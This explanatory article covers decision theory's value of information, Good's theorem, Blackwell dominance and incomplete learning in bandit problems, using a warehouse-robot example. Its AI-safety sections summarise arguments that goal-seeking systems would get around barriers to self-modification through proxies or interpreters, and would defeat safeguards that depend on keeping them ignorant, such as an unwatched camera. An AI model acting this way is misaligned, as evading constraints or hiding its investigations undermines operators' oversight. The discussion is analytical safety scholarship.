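# Value of information and whether capable agents keep limited world models

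## What it means for an agent's model of the world to have gaps

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of information is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can observe something before choosing, not counting any drawbacks of making the observation. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability. An agent that acts to bring about outcomes can often do better by learning more, so it has a reason to correct its picture of the world. People disagree about how far this reason extends. The disagreement matters in AI safety because some proposed safeguards depend on an AI system not knowing something, and a system with a strong enough reason to learn might soon find it out.

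Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for each pallet it puts away and loses reward for each one that ends up on the floor. Some of the shelves are unstable, and the robot does not know which. It picks the shelf it expects to give the best result. This makes it a consequentialist agent, meaning one that chooses actions for their expected outcomes. Its world model is whatever it uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict what will happen and what its actions will cause. In one robot this might be a floor plan with a number beside every shelf. In another it might be a neural network that slows the wheels near certain shelves, with no map that an engineer could point to. A gap is anything missing from the world model or wrong in it.

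Suppose the robot's prior, its probability before an observation, is 10% that shelf 14 is unstable. It nudges the shelf, and the shelf wobbles. If a nudge makes unstable shelves wobble 90% of the time and stable ones 10% of the time, then "unstable and wobbling" (0.1 × 0.9) is as likely as "stable and wobbling" (0.9 × 0.1), so the posterior, the probability after the observation, is 50%. The nudge is an example of exploration, which is action an agent takes at least partly to learn something. It would have been exploitation if the robot had just used the shelf that already looked safest.

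### Four kinds of gap

"The robot does not know which shelves are unstable" can describe several different situations, and they call for different repairs.

The mildest kind of gap is an unknown quantity. The robot's model includes a load limit for each shelf, but the robot is unsure what each limit is. Every nudge and every successful delivery shifts the posterior a little, usually towards the truth.

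If some of the shelves are on a mezzanine behind a locked door, they are an unobserved part of the robot's world. The robot may know that the mezzanine exists, and may even sensibly guess that its shelves are probably like the ones on the ground floor. But years of careful work on the ground floor will do little to improve that guess, because the robot can only make the relevant observations on the mezzanine.

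A missing variable is harder to deal with. Suppose the shelves in the east bay loosen in humid weather, but the robot's model has no variable for humidity. The robot finds the same shelf steady on Monday and shaky on Thursday, and treats the difference as chance. More nudging improves its estimate of how often the shelf wobbles, but brings it no closer to the cause. Its model is misspecified, meaning that it gives the truth zero probability. Updating multiplies the prior on each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the data, so a prior of zero stays at zero however much data the robot collects.

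Last, the model may contain a wrong causal link. Warehouse staff hang a green tag on each shelf after they bolt it to the wall. Green-tagged shelves almost never tip in the robot's records, and its model treats the tags as the cause. As long as the robot only watches, this error does no harm, and its predictions about tagged shelves are excellent. The error becomes harmful when the robot moves a tag to a loose shelf and then loads the shelf. The robot could discover the mistake by tagging a loose shelf and nudging it, provided that its model gives at least some probability to the tags having no effect. If the model gives that possibility zero probability, it is also misspecified, and the robot will attribute the fallen pallet to chance.

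### The argument that gaps are temporary

A simple argument suggests that such gaps should not last in a capable agent. A gap leads a consequentialist agent to make worse choices, which lowers its utility. A capable agent can recognise this loss and can investigate, so it will investigate and close the gap. If the argument is sound, gaps should close sooner as agents become more capable, and highly capable agents would rarely have lasting blind spots.

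The argument comes from a claim about self-improvement that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will have "drives" to model their own operation and to improve themselves, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The reasoning is clearest in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper. If a system finds a way to learn faster within its domain, it performs better for the rest of its future, so even a modest improvement is worth a lot to it. A botched change would last just as long, which gives the system a reason to understand itself in detail before it changes anything.

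In the talk, Omohundro also considers the obvious countermeasure of preventing the system from changing itself, which he thinks is hopeless. If the machine code is behind operating-system barriers, a system whose goals favour the change will try to get around them. If the system is given a revulsion to modifying itself, it may build proxy agents to do the modified computation, or run an interpreter on top of its own code and make the changes there. By the same reasoning, an agent will look for a way past the mezzanine door if the facts behind it are useful enough.

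This argument is informal, with no theorem about learning or experiment behind it. It is mostly about systems modelling and improving themselves, and says rather little about how they model the outside world. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extends the argument to the outside world. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes an agent likelier to achieve its goals. In a single sentence, Bostrom adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. They would value it as a means to their goals rather than out of curiosity, and he expressly warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the human taste for science.

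People who repeat the argument tend to drop the page of qualifications that follows it. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but that an agent which expects no clever bookmakers, or never bets, has little reason to make its beliefs consistent. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. If learning takes time, storage or processing, an agent may prefer to know less. Some agents might have ignorance of certain facts among their final goals, and an agent whose mind others can read may gain by not knowing something. His illustration is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps cognitive enhancement on the list, but again allows that agents with some goals, in some situations,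 would not pursue it. Omohundro makes a similar but much shorter qualification, that a system will remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources.

The argument is still strong in some cases despite these exceptions. Bostrom writes that an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly if it had fairly unbounded goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence. A modest goal also doesn't guarantee that an agent stops inquiring. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if it has nothing better to do.

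Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the premise about self-improvement, arguing that it is less likely than most models assume. Even if that is right, much of the question about world models remains open, because a robot can learn about shelf 14 without rewriting its own code.

### What the argument depends on

Given the qualifications and the four kinds of gap, the argument needs four conditions. An agent deliberately closes a gap only if the gap is relevant to its choices, conceivable within its model, accessible to investigation, and worth the effort of closing. Gaps can also close without the agent intending it, as when a shelf collapses in front of the robot or engineers retrain it.

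Relevance is the condition we can prove most about. As Bostrom notes, information has zero value to an agent if the agent knows it will never affect any of its decisions. The robot could change its beliefs a great deal by cataloguing the paint colour of every shelf. The information gain, which is the expected size of such a change whether or not it is useful, would be large, but the information would have no value. Mathematical work on the value of information shows when an observation can improve a choice. Other theorems concern what an agent's world model must contain if the agent does well on a broad enough range of tasks.

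In the humidity case, the robot cannot conceive of the variable it is missing. Omohundro remarks that economic competition and evolution remove only the irrationalities that some rival is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would consider every possible vulnerability. That assumes the system can list the possibilities, which an agent with a missing variable cannot do. In principle, a sufficiently reflective robot might notice that its errors come in clusters and give some probability to the vague hypothesis that its model lacks something. Whether such a suspicion arises in practice, and whether it leads to a better model, is an empirical question. The evidence comes from the mathematics of learning with misspecified models, studies of people and firms that already had the revealing data, and observations of how language-model agents respond to surprising results.

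Accessibility fails at the locked door, and also when the only available test would destroy the agent. If the robot can learn how much weight a shelf can hold only by loading it until it falls, and the falling shelf would crush the robot, then the experiment leads into a trap, a state from which the agent cannot recover. Theorems about exploration and attempts to recover knowledge that a developer has tried to keep from an AI system are both relevant to accessibility.

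The cost condition depends heavily on how much the agent cares about the future. The robot makes no deliveries while it nudges shelves, and the benefit comes later. Theorists describe this trade-off with a discount factor, γ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on a reward one step later. If a step is a day and γ = 0.99, a pallet saved a hundred days from now counts for about 0.37 of a pallet saved today, and testing shelves may well be worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, it counts for less than one part in thirty thousand. A patient agent, one with γ near 1, will therefore run tests that an impatient one skips. Impatience can lead to incomplete learning, in which the agent stops experimenting for good while still wrong or uncertain about something relevant. For example, after two early wobbles in aisle 6, the robot might avoid the aisle from then on and never find out that most of its shelves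 are sound.

The theory of costly experimentation and studies of how people search both deal with gaps in an agent's model of the world. Designers can also encourage an agent to investigate more by giving it intrinsic reward, which is reward for novelty, surprise or learning apart from its task, or by using active learning, in which the learner chooses which data to obtain. Experiments with such systems show what extra motivation to investigate can achieve, but they are weaker evidence about what an agent would do without it.

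In all four conditions, the agent has to judge whether information is relevant and worth the effort of getting it, using the same world model that contains the gap. A robot that attributes every fallen pallet to bad luck will estimate that an investigation is worth nothing, and given its model the estimate is correct. So the second step of the argument, that a capable agent can recognise what it loses because of a gap, is a stronger claim than it seems. Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. That is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't show that an agent will notice any particular gap.

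### Wanting to close a gap and being able to

People often conflate the claim that capable agents would want to close the gaps in their world models with the claim that they could. "Want" need not imply an inner life. Salib treats such words as metaphors for how a system will act if it can carry out complex plans to maximise an objective. Whether an agent wants to close a gap depends mostly on the gap's relevance and the resources needed to close it, while access affects whether it can. Conceivability affects both, since an agent can hardly set out to measure something its model has no place for.

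The passage about barriers in Omohundro's talk moves very quickly from the claim that a system would try to get around an obstacle to the claim that it would succeed. It gives a reason for the first claim, but bases the second on the remark that there are "a million ways to get around constraints". That remark is a judgement about how powerful the system is and how good the constraints are, and some constraints are much better than others.

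*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) used a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how much an agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. On this view, even a system strongly motivated to predict better could get stuck for lack of observations, so its access to data is the important thing to monitor. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper agreed that prediction eventually can't improve without new data, and that strict limits on data would probably slow an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves). But the commenter questioned where the limit lies, arguing that the paper's conclusion follows only if the difficulty of improving prediction rises at least in proportion to intelligence over the relevant range, and that the paper gave little support for this.

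The objection seems fair. Both sides agree that thinking cannot fully replace observation, but they disagree about how much a capable system can infer from the observations it already has. The robot has never been on the mezzanine, but it may have the delivery records, the repair invoices and the date staff stopped storing heavy goods there. A good enough reasoner might be able to identify the bad shelves from those alone.

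### Why it matters for safety

The same worry comes up when people propose to keep an AI system safe by keeping it uninformed. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists this as one way of "stunting" a system, or limiting its capabilities. It notes that a system limited enough to be safe may be too limited to be useful, and that a strong system may infer a great deal from what looks like very little information.

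A safeguard that relies on ignorance lasts only while at least one of the four conditions fails, and its reliability depends on which one. Suppose the operators don't want the robot to learn that the safety camera in aisle 3 is off at night. If the robot has no use for the fact, the safeguard lasts until the robot's task changes and the camera starts to matter. If finding out would take too long, the safeguard lasts until sensing or computation gets faster. If the robot has no access to the camera's schedule, the operators also need to know what it could work out from the footage that reaches the night office. And if the robot has no concept of being watched, the operators are relying on a fact about its world model that may be very hard for them to check.

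Ignorance can also be dangerous. The robot that does not know which shelves are unstable may drop a pallet on somebody, so its operators have good reason to want it to learn this quickly. They would like it to learn everything about shelves and nothing about cameras, but both kinds of knowledge may come from the same habit of investigating whatever affects its deliveries.

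## Why free information helps an expected-utility maximiser

Decision theory has an exact version of the idea that a capable agent has a reason to close relevant gaps in its world model. If an agent maximises expected utility and an observation is free, observing before choosing never lowers the agent's expected utility, and raises it whenever some possible result would make a different act better. The proof is short and shows which assumptions the result needs.

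### The formula and the proof

Suppose an agent has a list of possible acts. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of act a on the agent's prior, EU(a | e) for its expected utility after the agent has observed result e, and P(e) for the prior probability of that result. The value of the observation is

V = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

The value of information is the average, over the possible results, of the expected utility of the best act given each result, minus the expected utility of the act that looks best now.

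To see that V cannot be negative, call the act that looks best now a*. The agent can still choose a* after any result, so the best act after result e must be at least as good as a*:

maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e), for every e

This remains true when we average both sides over the results. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they are, average to its prior. When the warehouse robot nudges shelf 14, a wobble (probability 18%) raises its probability that the shelf is unstable from 10% to 50%, and no wobble (82%) lowers it to about 1.2%. The weighted average of 50% and 1.2% is 10%. So the right-hand side, the utility of sticking with a*, averages to EU(a*), which is the amount the formula subtracts. V is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only if a* remains among the best acts after every possible result.

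Philosophers usually call this Good's theorem. The statistician I. J. Good proved it in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, but claimed little originality. According to Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, Good cited Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work as a partial anticipation, and Leonard Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected forerunner, a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the real contribution was defining the value of gathering evidence, and he traces that definition to Hosiasson's paper.

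The philosopher Frank Ramsey reached this result in the 1920s, in a manuscript first published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. He treated the best outcome an agent can expect as a function φ(p) of the probability p it assigns to some unknown proposition. Under his assumptions, the graph of φ curves upwards everywhere. An observation moves the agent from p to one of two new probabilities, r or s, on either side of p. On an upward curve, the average height at r and s is greater than the height at p, so the observation brings a gain unless p = r = s, in which case it is irrelevant.

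Ramsey's agent can adjust its action continuously. If an agent instead has only a short list of acts, the graph is made of straight segments that meet at corners. When r and s lie on the same segment as p, the gain is zero even though the agent's beliefs have changed.

### One decision and several tests

Suppose the robot has a pallet to put away. Leaving it on the floor rack yields a utility of 50 for certain. Putting it on a high shelf yields 100 if the shelf is sound and 0 if not, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to the shelf being sound. The high shelf therefore has an expected utility of 40, so without further information the robot uses the floor rack and gets 50.

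If an inspection revealed the shelf's condition perfectly, the robot would get 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise use the floor rack for 50. Its expected utility would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so perfect information is worth 70 − 50 = 20.

Now suppose the robot has a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the shelf is sound. A favourable result has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and it raises the probability that the shelf is sound to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The robot then uses the high shelf. An unfavourable result lowers the probability to about 0.14, and the robot uses the floor. The average payoff is 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 = 60, compared with 50 without the test, so the test is worth 10. The test can still leave the robot worse off. With probability 0.12, the shelf is unsound but the result is favourable, so the robot uses the high shelf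 and gets nothing instead of 50.

With a test that is right 60% of the time, a favourable result raises the probability only to 0.5. The high shelf is then worth exactly 50, the same as the floor, so the test is worth nothing. Above 60%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds half a point of value. Between 40% and 60%, no result can make the high shelf the better choice. (A test that is right less than 40% of the time is useful again, because the robot can read it backwards.)

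### When one experiment is always better

The 80% test is more valuable than the 60% test in this decision, and a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives the condition for such a ranking to hold in every decision. If two experiments bear on the same unknown facts, the first is at least as valuable as the second in every decision problem, and for every prior, if and only if someone could reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's. Economists call this "garbling", and the noise must not depend on the unknown facts. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves that both conditions are also equivalent to a third, that the first experiment spreads the agent's possible posteriors more widely around the same average.

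Garbling cannot help because an agent with the better experiment can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with the worse one. The converse is harder to prove, and in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) Blackwell proved it only for two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extended it to experiments with infinitely many.

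The 60% test is a garbling of the 80% test. If the robot reverses each result of the 80% test with probability one third, the results are right 60% of the time. The 80% test is therefore at least as good for any decision about the shelf, whatever the payoffs.

Most pairs of experiments have no such ranking. Suppose a strict inspector passes half the sound shelves and none of the unsound ones, while a lenient inspector passes every sound shelf and half the unsound ones. If the floor rack is worth 50 points, the strict inspector is worth 10 to the robot and the lenient one 5. If the floor rack is worth only 20, the robot would use the high shelf without an inspection. The strict inspector is then worth nothing, because even a shelf that fails has a 25% chance of being sound, so using it is worth 25 points, more than the floor rack. The lenient inspector is worth 6. So in general we can't say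 that one agent has smaller gaps in its world model than another without saying what they have to decide.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The 60% test is worthless because the robot starts with a clear preference for the floor, and the test can't shift its beliefs enough to change that preference. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) states it using a dial that sets how informative a signal is, starting from zero. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and possible signals, and that the probability of each signal varies smoothly as the dial leaves zero. It also assumes that at zero the agent makes the same choice whatever the signal, and that its best choice changes continuously from there. Under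 these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the dial is at zero.

The reason is that turning the dial slightly only changes how often each signal appears in each state. In any given state, when one signal becomes more likely, others become less likely. The agent takes almost the same act after every signal, so its payoff barely changes. Ramsey's agent, which adjusts its action continuously, does gain a little, but the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the shift in its beliefs, so halving a small shift reduces the gain to about a quarter.

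If a small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin and a large amount is worth something, the value must rise faster than the quantity somewhere in between. Chade and Schlee point out that agents who pay by the unit will therefore not buy small quantities of information, and that a small change in price can make them switch from buying none to buying a lot.

An agent with gaps in its world model can therefore make serious mistakes by judging tests one at a time. One 60% test is worth nothing to the robot, but two independent 60% tests are worth 2.4 together, because two favourable results raise the probability that the shelf is sound to 0.6. The robot has to look at least two tests ahead, because if it considers only whether the next test is worth running, it will never run any, even if they are nearly free.

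The Radner and Stiglitz result does not hold for every prior. If the robot's prior were 0.5, it would be indifferent between the shelf and the floor, and even a 55% test would be worth 2.5. The result also depends on how one measures information, as Radner and Stiglitz pointed out. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the agent's posterior moves from its prior on average, for example by the expected drop in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He then gives the agent whichever experiment of that size best suits its decision. On this measure, the first small amount of information always has positive marginal value, provided the agent faces a real choice.

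The robot's case shows how both results can be right. The 60% test reduces entropy by about 0.028 bits on average, and so does an inspection that reveals the shelf's condition about one time in 35 and otherwise reveals nothing. The test is worth nothing, but the inspection is worth about 0.57 because it can change the robot's choice when it works. Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the agent gets the least useful experiment for each amount of information. With finitely many acts, small amounts of information are then worthless for almost any prior. The value of a small amount of information therefore depends greatly on whether an agent can choose its own experiments or has to take whatever evidence it gets.

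### Where the theorem fails

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified claim that informed decisions are always at least as good in expectation "clearly false". The proof does need several assumptions, which Skyrms lists. One is that making the observation doesn't change the facts or the available acts. He illustrates it with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is dry. A nudge that loosens a shelf's bolts would break the same assumption.

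The theorem can also fail when other agents react to what the agent learns. *The Action Value of Information and the Natural Transparency Limit* (Muendler, 2005) models investors for whom each extra signal about a risky asset shrinks its excess return, the extra they earn for holding it instead of something safe. Past a certain number of signals, the expected benefit of another is negative, and rational investors would pay to prevent disclosure. The usual reply is that such information isn't free, because it triggers a reaction that hurts the investor. An investor who could learn the same thing without affecting the market would still be right to do so. This reply saves the theorem but narrows its scope. If the robot's operators tighten its rules whenever they see it studying a camera, the theorem doesn't imply that it should study the camera where they can see it.

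The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update correctly and then choose the best act. Suppose the robot knows that it will treat a 55% test as a 90% test. It will use the high shelf after every favourable result, even though the floor would be better given the correct posterior, and its average payoff will fall from 50 to 47.5. It should refuse the test or arrange to ignore it. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, and so has good reason to avoid hearing it or to have himself tied up.

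Skyrms replies by stating exactly what the agent must expect. His requirement, condition M, is that if the agent supposes its later probability for a claim will be x, its present probability for that claim, given that supposition, is also x. Ulysses violates it because he thinks the rocks are dangerous even supposing that he will come to doubt it. When condition M holds, the theorem holds, even if the agent learns no proposition for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had already extended Good's argument to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light. Condition M makes the theorem much more general, but it concerns what the agent expects of its own updating, so an agent that wrongly trusts itself will satisfy it and may still be worse off for learning.

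The theorem can also fail when the agent does not maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the robot uses the square of the probability. Without a test, the high shelf is worth 0.4² × 100 = 16, so the robot uses the floor and gets 50. After a favourable result from a test that is right 80% of the time, the shelf is worth about 0.73² × 100, or 53, so the robot would switch. But before the test, the plan of testing and following the result gives 0 with probability 0.12, 50 with probability 0.56 and 100 with probability 0.32. That plan is worth 0.88² × 50 + 0.32² × 50, or about 44, so the robot refuses the test even though it is free. It would accept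 a free perfect test, which raises the value of its position to 58.

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that gathering more evidence before a decision is not instrumentally rational when the gains from good evidence do not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. One reply is that the loss comes from a conflict between the robot's present and later preferences. If it could commit now to using the floor whatever the test showed, the test would do it no harm. Some go further and treat the robot's refusal of the test as a reason to reject the theory. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), by contrast, regard this kind of risk-avoidance as widespread and intuitively rational, and conclude that if it is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable. Whichever side is right, an agent that did weigh risks this way would leave some relevant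 gaps in its world model open on purpose, even when it could close them for nothing.

Imprecise probabilities cause similar trouble. An agent with too little evidence to settle on one probability may use a range, and judge each act by its worst expected utility over that range. Suppose the robot is sure that shelf A has exactly a 50% chance of being sound, and has no idea about shelf B, whose condition is independent of A's. Using A pays 100 if it is sound, and the floor now pays 40, so the robot uses A for an expected 50. A free report then reveals whether the two shelves are in the same condition. If they are, the robot's probability that A is sound must equal its probability for B, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they are not, the probability for A could again be anything from 0 to 1. Either way, A is now worth 0 in the worst case, so the robot chooses the floor and gets 40 instead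 of the expected 50 it would have had without the report.

Committing in advance helps here as well. Whitmeyer analyses an agent that chooses a complete plan before the observation, judging each plan by its worst case. Such an agent can plan to use A whatever the report reveals, so information cannot make it worse off. An agent that re-evaluates its options after each observation can be made worse off. Replying instead that a rational agent should have precise probabilities doesn't help predict an agent that lacks them.

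Under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, an agent may also refuse free information. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box before the agent chooses. An evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse to look, because he would then take both boxes whatever he saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms instead ranks acts by what they cause. Under this causal decision theory, Good's theorem holds, provided that the observation is free and does nothing except inform the agent about the state of the world.

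### What the theorem leaves open

Even when the theorem applies, an observation that cannot change the agent's choice has zero value, so the agent may make it or skip it. Pettigrew presents Graham Oddie's parallel theorem that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs and often raises it. But this gives an agent a reason to learn only if it values accuracy for its own sake. Some designers build in that value by rewarding information gain directly.

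The agent also calculates the value of an observation from its own prior, so the robot with no variable for humidity would value even a free hygrometer at zero.

The theorem compares choosing now with making an observation and then choosing, so it does not imply that an agent should keep gathering free information indefinitely. Skyrms points out that an agent that always took free information would never act if such information were always available and the agent could always postpone its decision.

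Real observations are rarely free. The 80% test is worth 10 points to the robot. If running it means giving up 11 points' worth of deliveries, the robot does better to skip the test and put the pallet on the floor.

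## What a rational agent leaves unlearned when information has a cost

An agent that correctly weighs the cost of observations will leave some relevant gaps in its world model, sometimes permanently. How much it leaves unlearned depends largely on how patient it is and on whether the world stays the same long enough for old observations to remain useful.

### One trial of an untried option

Suppose the warehouse robot takes pallets to the upper floor by a ramp, which earns it s points a day, where s is between 0 and 1. Engineers then install a lift. With probability p, the lift suits the robot's pallets and would earn it 1 point every day. Otherwise the lift would earn it nothing. A single day's trial reveals which. (A trial that could destroy the robot raises further problems.)

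If the robot stays with the ramp, its total discounted earnings are

s + γs + γ²s + … = s/(1−γ)

If it tries the lift, then with probability p it earns 1/(1−γ) in total. With probability 1−p it earns nothing today and goes back to the ramp tomorrow, for a total of γs/(1−γ). Multiplying everything by 1−γ, the trial is worthwhile if

p + (1−p)γs > s, which rearranges to p > s(1−γ)/(1−γs)

With s = 0.5, the threshold for p is 0.33 at γ = 0.5, 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient robot, with γ near 1, will therefore test a lift it considers very probably useless, while an impatient one will ignore a lift with a decent chance of doubling its earnings.

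We can also split the condition into a loss and a gain. The trial lowers expected earnings on the first day by s − p. In return, the robot has a chance p of earning an extra 1 − s on every later day, which is worth γp(1−s)/(1−γ) today. If p = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the loss is 0.3 points, while the gain is 0.9 points at γ = 0.9 but only 0.1 at γ = 0.5.

Driving up the ramp teaches the robot nothing about the lift, so p stays the same, and a trial that isn't worthwhile today won't be worthwhile tomorrow either. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, the robot uses the ramp forever and never finds out whether the lift is better, which is called incomplete learning. The robot makes no mistake in doing this, even though there is a one-in-twenty chance that the lift would have doubled its earnings.

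The robot expects to lose little by not trying the lift. If it already knew the lift's condition, it would earn p(1−s)/(1−γ) more in total, on average. When p is at or below the threshold, this is less than s, the ramp's earnings for one day. But this average depends on the robot's own prior. If the engineers know that the lift works and the robot gives that a probability of 0.05, they will see it lose 5 points (at γ = 0.9) by never trying the lift.

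### Giving up after bad luck

In the first example, the robot is ignorant because it never tries the lift. When results are noisy, an agent can also try a good option, get a poor result by chance and never try it again.

Suppose a good lift works on 80% of days and a bad one on 20%. The robot earns 1 point on each day it uses the lift and the lift works, and 0.5 on each day it uses the ramp. It initially gives the lift a 50% chance of being good. Each success multiplies the odds that the lift is good by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The robot does best by using the lift until failures outnumber successes by some number k, then returning to the ramp permanently. A more patient robot has a larger k. The chance that a good lift's failures ever outnumber its successes by k is (0.2/0.8)ᵏ, or one in 4ᵏ.

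| Discount factor γ | Lowest p worth a trial in the first example (s = 0.5) | Excess of failures at which the robot abandons the unreliable lift | Chance that it abandons a good lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.1% |

At γ = 0.9, the robot gives up when it assigns a probability of 1/17 to the lift being good. This probability is well calibrated, since across many such robots and warehouses, one in 17 abandoned lifts would be good. Each robot knows the lift it abandons might be good, and correctly judges that checking is not worthwhile.

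### The Gittins index

Both examples are bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the chosen option's payoff. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and each option is called an arm. The problem has a reputation for difficulty. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

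In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones found a way for an agent to choose among several untried options without planning for every possible sequence of trials and results. The agent calculates a number called the Gittins index for each option separately and always uses the option with the highest index. An option's index is the guaranteed daily payment that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and using the option with the right to switch to the payment at any time. No other policy does better if the options are independent, unused options stay the same, the future is endless and the agent discounts it by a constant factor.

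Solving the threshold formula for s gives the lift with a one-day trial an index of p/(1−γ+γp). If p = 0.2, the lift's expected payoff is 0.2 points a day, but its index is 0.33 at γ = 0.5, 0.71 at γ = 0.9 and 0.96 at γ = 0.99. The index exceeds the expected payoff by the value of being able to learn about the lift and act on the result. A robot with γ = 0.9 would therefore try this lift before a ramp that reliably earns 0.6.

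The index can also show that an agent is right to remain ignorant even when it is almost certain that a better option exists. Suppose the robot's site has 10,000 untried lifts, each with an independent probability of 0.0005 of being good. The chance that at least one is good is over 99%. But at γ = 0.999 each lift has an index of only 0.33, so a robot with a ramp that earns 0.5 should never try any. It would need about 2,000 trials on average to find a good lift, which is too many at that discount factor. At γ = 0.9999, the index is 0.83 and the robot should start trying the lifts one by one.

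### Incomplete learning in theory

Economists first found incomplete learning when studying prices. A seller sees how many people buy at the price it charges, but not how many would have bought at another price. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who discounts future profits and follows an optimal policy for choosing from a finite list of prices may never learn the true demand (described in Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010, *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*).

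Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the problem may persist even if the seller can choose any price and so can experiment with small, cheap changes. Harrison and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two demand models. A customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9 × price in the first and 0.8 − 0.3 × price in the second. The best price is about 0.78 in the first and 1.33 in the second. At a price of exactly 1, the customer buys with probability 50% in both, so a sale is no evidence for either model.

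Suppose the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3 and sets the price that maximises its expected revenue from the next customer. That price is exactly 1. Whether or not the customer buys, the seller's posterior is still 2/3, so it charges every later customer 1 as well. If the first model is true, the seller loses about 8% of the revenue it could have earned, and if the second is true, it loses about 6%.

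This seller is completely myopic. If it had looked ahead, it might have charged 0.9, lowering its expected revenue per customer from 0.5 to 0.495. The probability of a sale would then be 59% in the first model and 53% in the second, so every customer would provide some evidence about which model is true. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller learns the true model exponentially fast under any policy that keeps the two sale probabilities at least a fixed distance apart. They also describe two modified myopic policies whose total expected revenue shortfall, compared with that of a seller who knows the true demand, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

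McLennan's result is more surprising because his seller does look ahead. For some demand curves, even the optimal policy has a positive probability of ending at the uninformative price. This is partly because the cost of a small price change is proportional to its square. As with Ramsey's agent in the previous section, the value of a small amount of information is also roughly proportional to the square of the shift in beliefs. Halving the price change therefore cuts both the cost and the benefit to about a quarter, so a smaller experiment doesn't improve the ratio of benefit to cost. A large change might be worthwhile, but only if the seller is patient enough.

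Later work showed that incomplete learning extends beyond these examples. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much broader class of problems in which an agent can give up reward now for information that may raise its rewards later. They found that the agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases and not in others. Philippe Aghion and colleagues extended Rothschild's finding to a similarly broad range of choices in 1991. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, showed that discounting leads an agent following the Gittins index to learn incompletely in a general class of bandit problems.

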